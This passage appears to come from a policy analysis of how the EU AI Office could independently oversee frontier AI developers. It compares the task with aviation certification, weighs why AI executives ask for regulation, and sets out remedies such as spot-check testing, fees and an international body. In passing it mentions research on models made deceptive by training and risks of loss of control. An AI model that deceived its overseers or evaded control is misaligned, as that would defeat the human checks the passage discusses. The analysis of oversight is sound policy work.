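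Europe's aviation regulator had relied heavily on the FAA's original work, but this time it reviewed the aircraft itself and made its own test flights before allowing it back into service in January 2021. It needed Boeing's data for the review, which Boeing had reason to provide because it needed the regulator's approval. This is probably the most useful part of the comparison for the AI Office, because it shows that a foreign regulator can check an American product independently when the maker can't sell without its consent.

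The comparison fails in several ways:

- Engineers broadly agree on what a safe aircraft must do, while there is no similar agreement for a frontier model.
- An approved aircraft design changes slowly, but a developer can alter a model within weeks.
- Nobody can overlook an airliner crash, but a model's part in an attack may never come to light.
- Authorities can ground a fleet but can't recall downloaded model weights.

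Most of these differences make an AI regulator's work harder. They strengthen the case for independent checks, but they also suggest that the power to approve releases would achieve less in AI than it has in aviation.

### Why developers ask for stricter rules

Some developers want such a power. In summer 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three want independent outsiders to test models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models. All three want the United States to lead. Amodei would give a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, the power to block a release.

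The executives may be sincerely worried. A company that fears both an accident and losing customers has good reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too. Amodei's September essay fits this reading, because he argued that regulating every American frontier company would work best and that companies should coordinate voluntarily until such regulation exists. His plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own releases.

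On the other reading, the companies want an advantage. Large developers can pay for audits that would ruin a small one, and a body led by the US could give them a friendlier regulator than Brussels. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, which gives some grounds for suspicion. Amodei's proposal also has limits that suit American companies. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion article by the civic movement Eumans, he would let democratic countries slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows.

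The three plans apply only to the most powerful models, which weakens the suspicion that they are meant to crush small competitors. They could still hurt a company that is about to catch up, and even someone who sincerely fears a technology may prefer the rules that cost their own company least.

Regulators can ask whether a developer's proposed rule would constrain the developer when complying is inconvenient, without having to settle why the developer proposed it. A law that lets an agency delay Anthropic's next model would do this, but a promise of outside evaluation on terms the company negotiates might not.

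### Remedies and what each could change

| Remedy | Part of the argument it answers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing capacity | The regulator has no adequate expertise of its own | Developers pay specialists far more |
| Verification of providers' claims | The regulator has to take the developer's word | Checks still need access to models and records |
| Fees on developers | The regulator can't afford independent work | The EU would need new legislation |
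| An international body | Developers can favour more lenient markets | The US opposes international regulation |
| European frontier models | Foreign companies or governments can cut off access | A European developer could also withhold information |

In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group urged Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would also let the Office address risks beyond those in the latest scandal. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist spending all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control.

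Hiring alone won't keep evaluators' skills current. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that technical credibility requires real research, and notes that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power. Based on the calculation for the hacking model, the Office could probably test models with a tiny fraction of Europe's computing power, but research on how training makes a model deceptive would need much more than testing does.

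Pour Demain also signed an open letter to the European Council in November, together with The Future Society, the French group CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories ask EU leaders to support full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

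The Office can check a developer's results without repeating every test. Suppose a developer reports that its model never broke into a practice network in 100 runs, although the true success rate is 34%. If the Office does twenty runs itself, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.02%, so it would almost certainly discover that the report was false. If the true rate is 3%, all twenty runs would fail 54% of the time, so a small sample can expose gross misreporting but often misses smaller errors. The Office could also check a developer's reported compute against the developer's chip records and electricity bills.

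Fees could pay for this work. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income, but has no comparable fee for providers of general-purpose models. It would be a mistake to base their fee on net income too, since a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing. A fee of 0.05% of turnover would raise €10 million from a company with €20 billion in sales, so five such companies would more than cover the Office's whole €46.5 million budget. A developer couldn't stop paying a compulsory fee when it disliked the result, as it can with an evaluator's contract, though the Office might still worry about losing income if a large developer left Europe.

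Investment in European models would reduce the EU's exposure to another American order, but it could make regulatory capture more likely. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect when they argued for self-regulation in 2023. A government that had spent billions on a national developer might be even less willing to see the AI Office withdraw that developer's model.

An international body would make it harder for developers to favour lenient markets. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter supporting Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. The board would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of major incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio,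 did not sign because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, a register would be useful because it could help other companies avoid the same mistakes.

Such a body would need the cooperation of the governments that host the developers. President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for regulation at the United Nations in September. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the Commission hopes this will make an agreement easier. EU ministers called for a global pact on 1 December, though von der Leyen has said discussions with Congress will take time.
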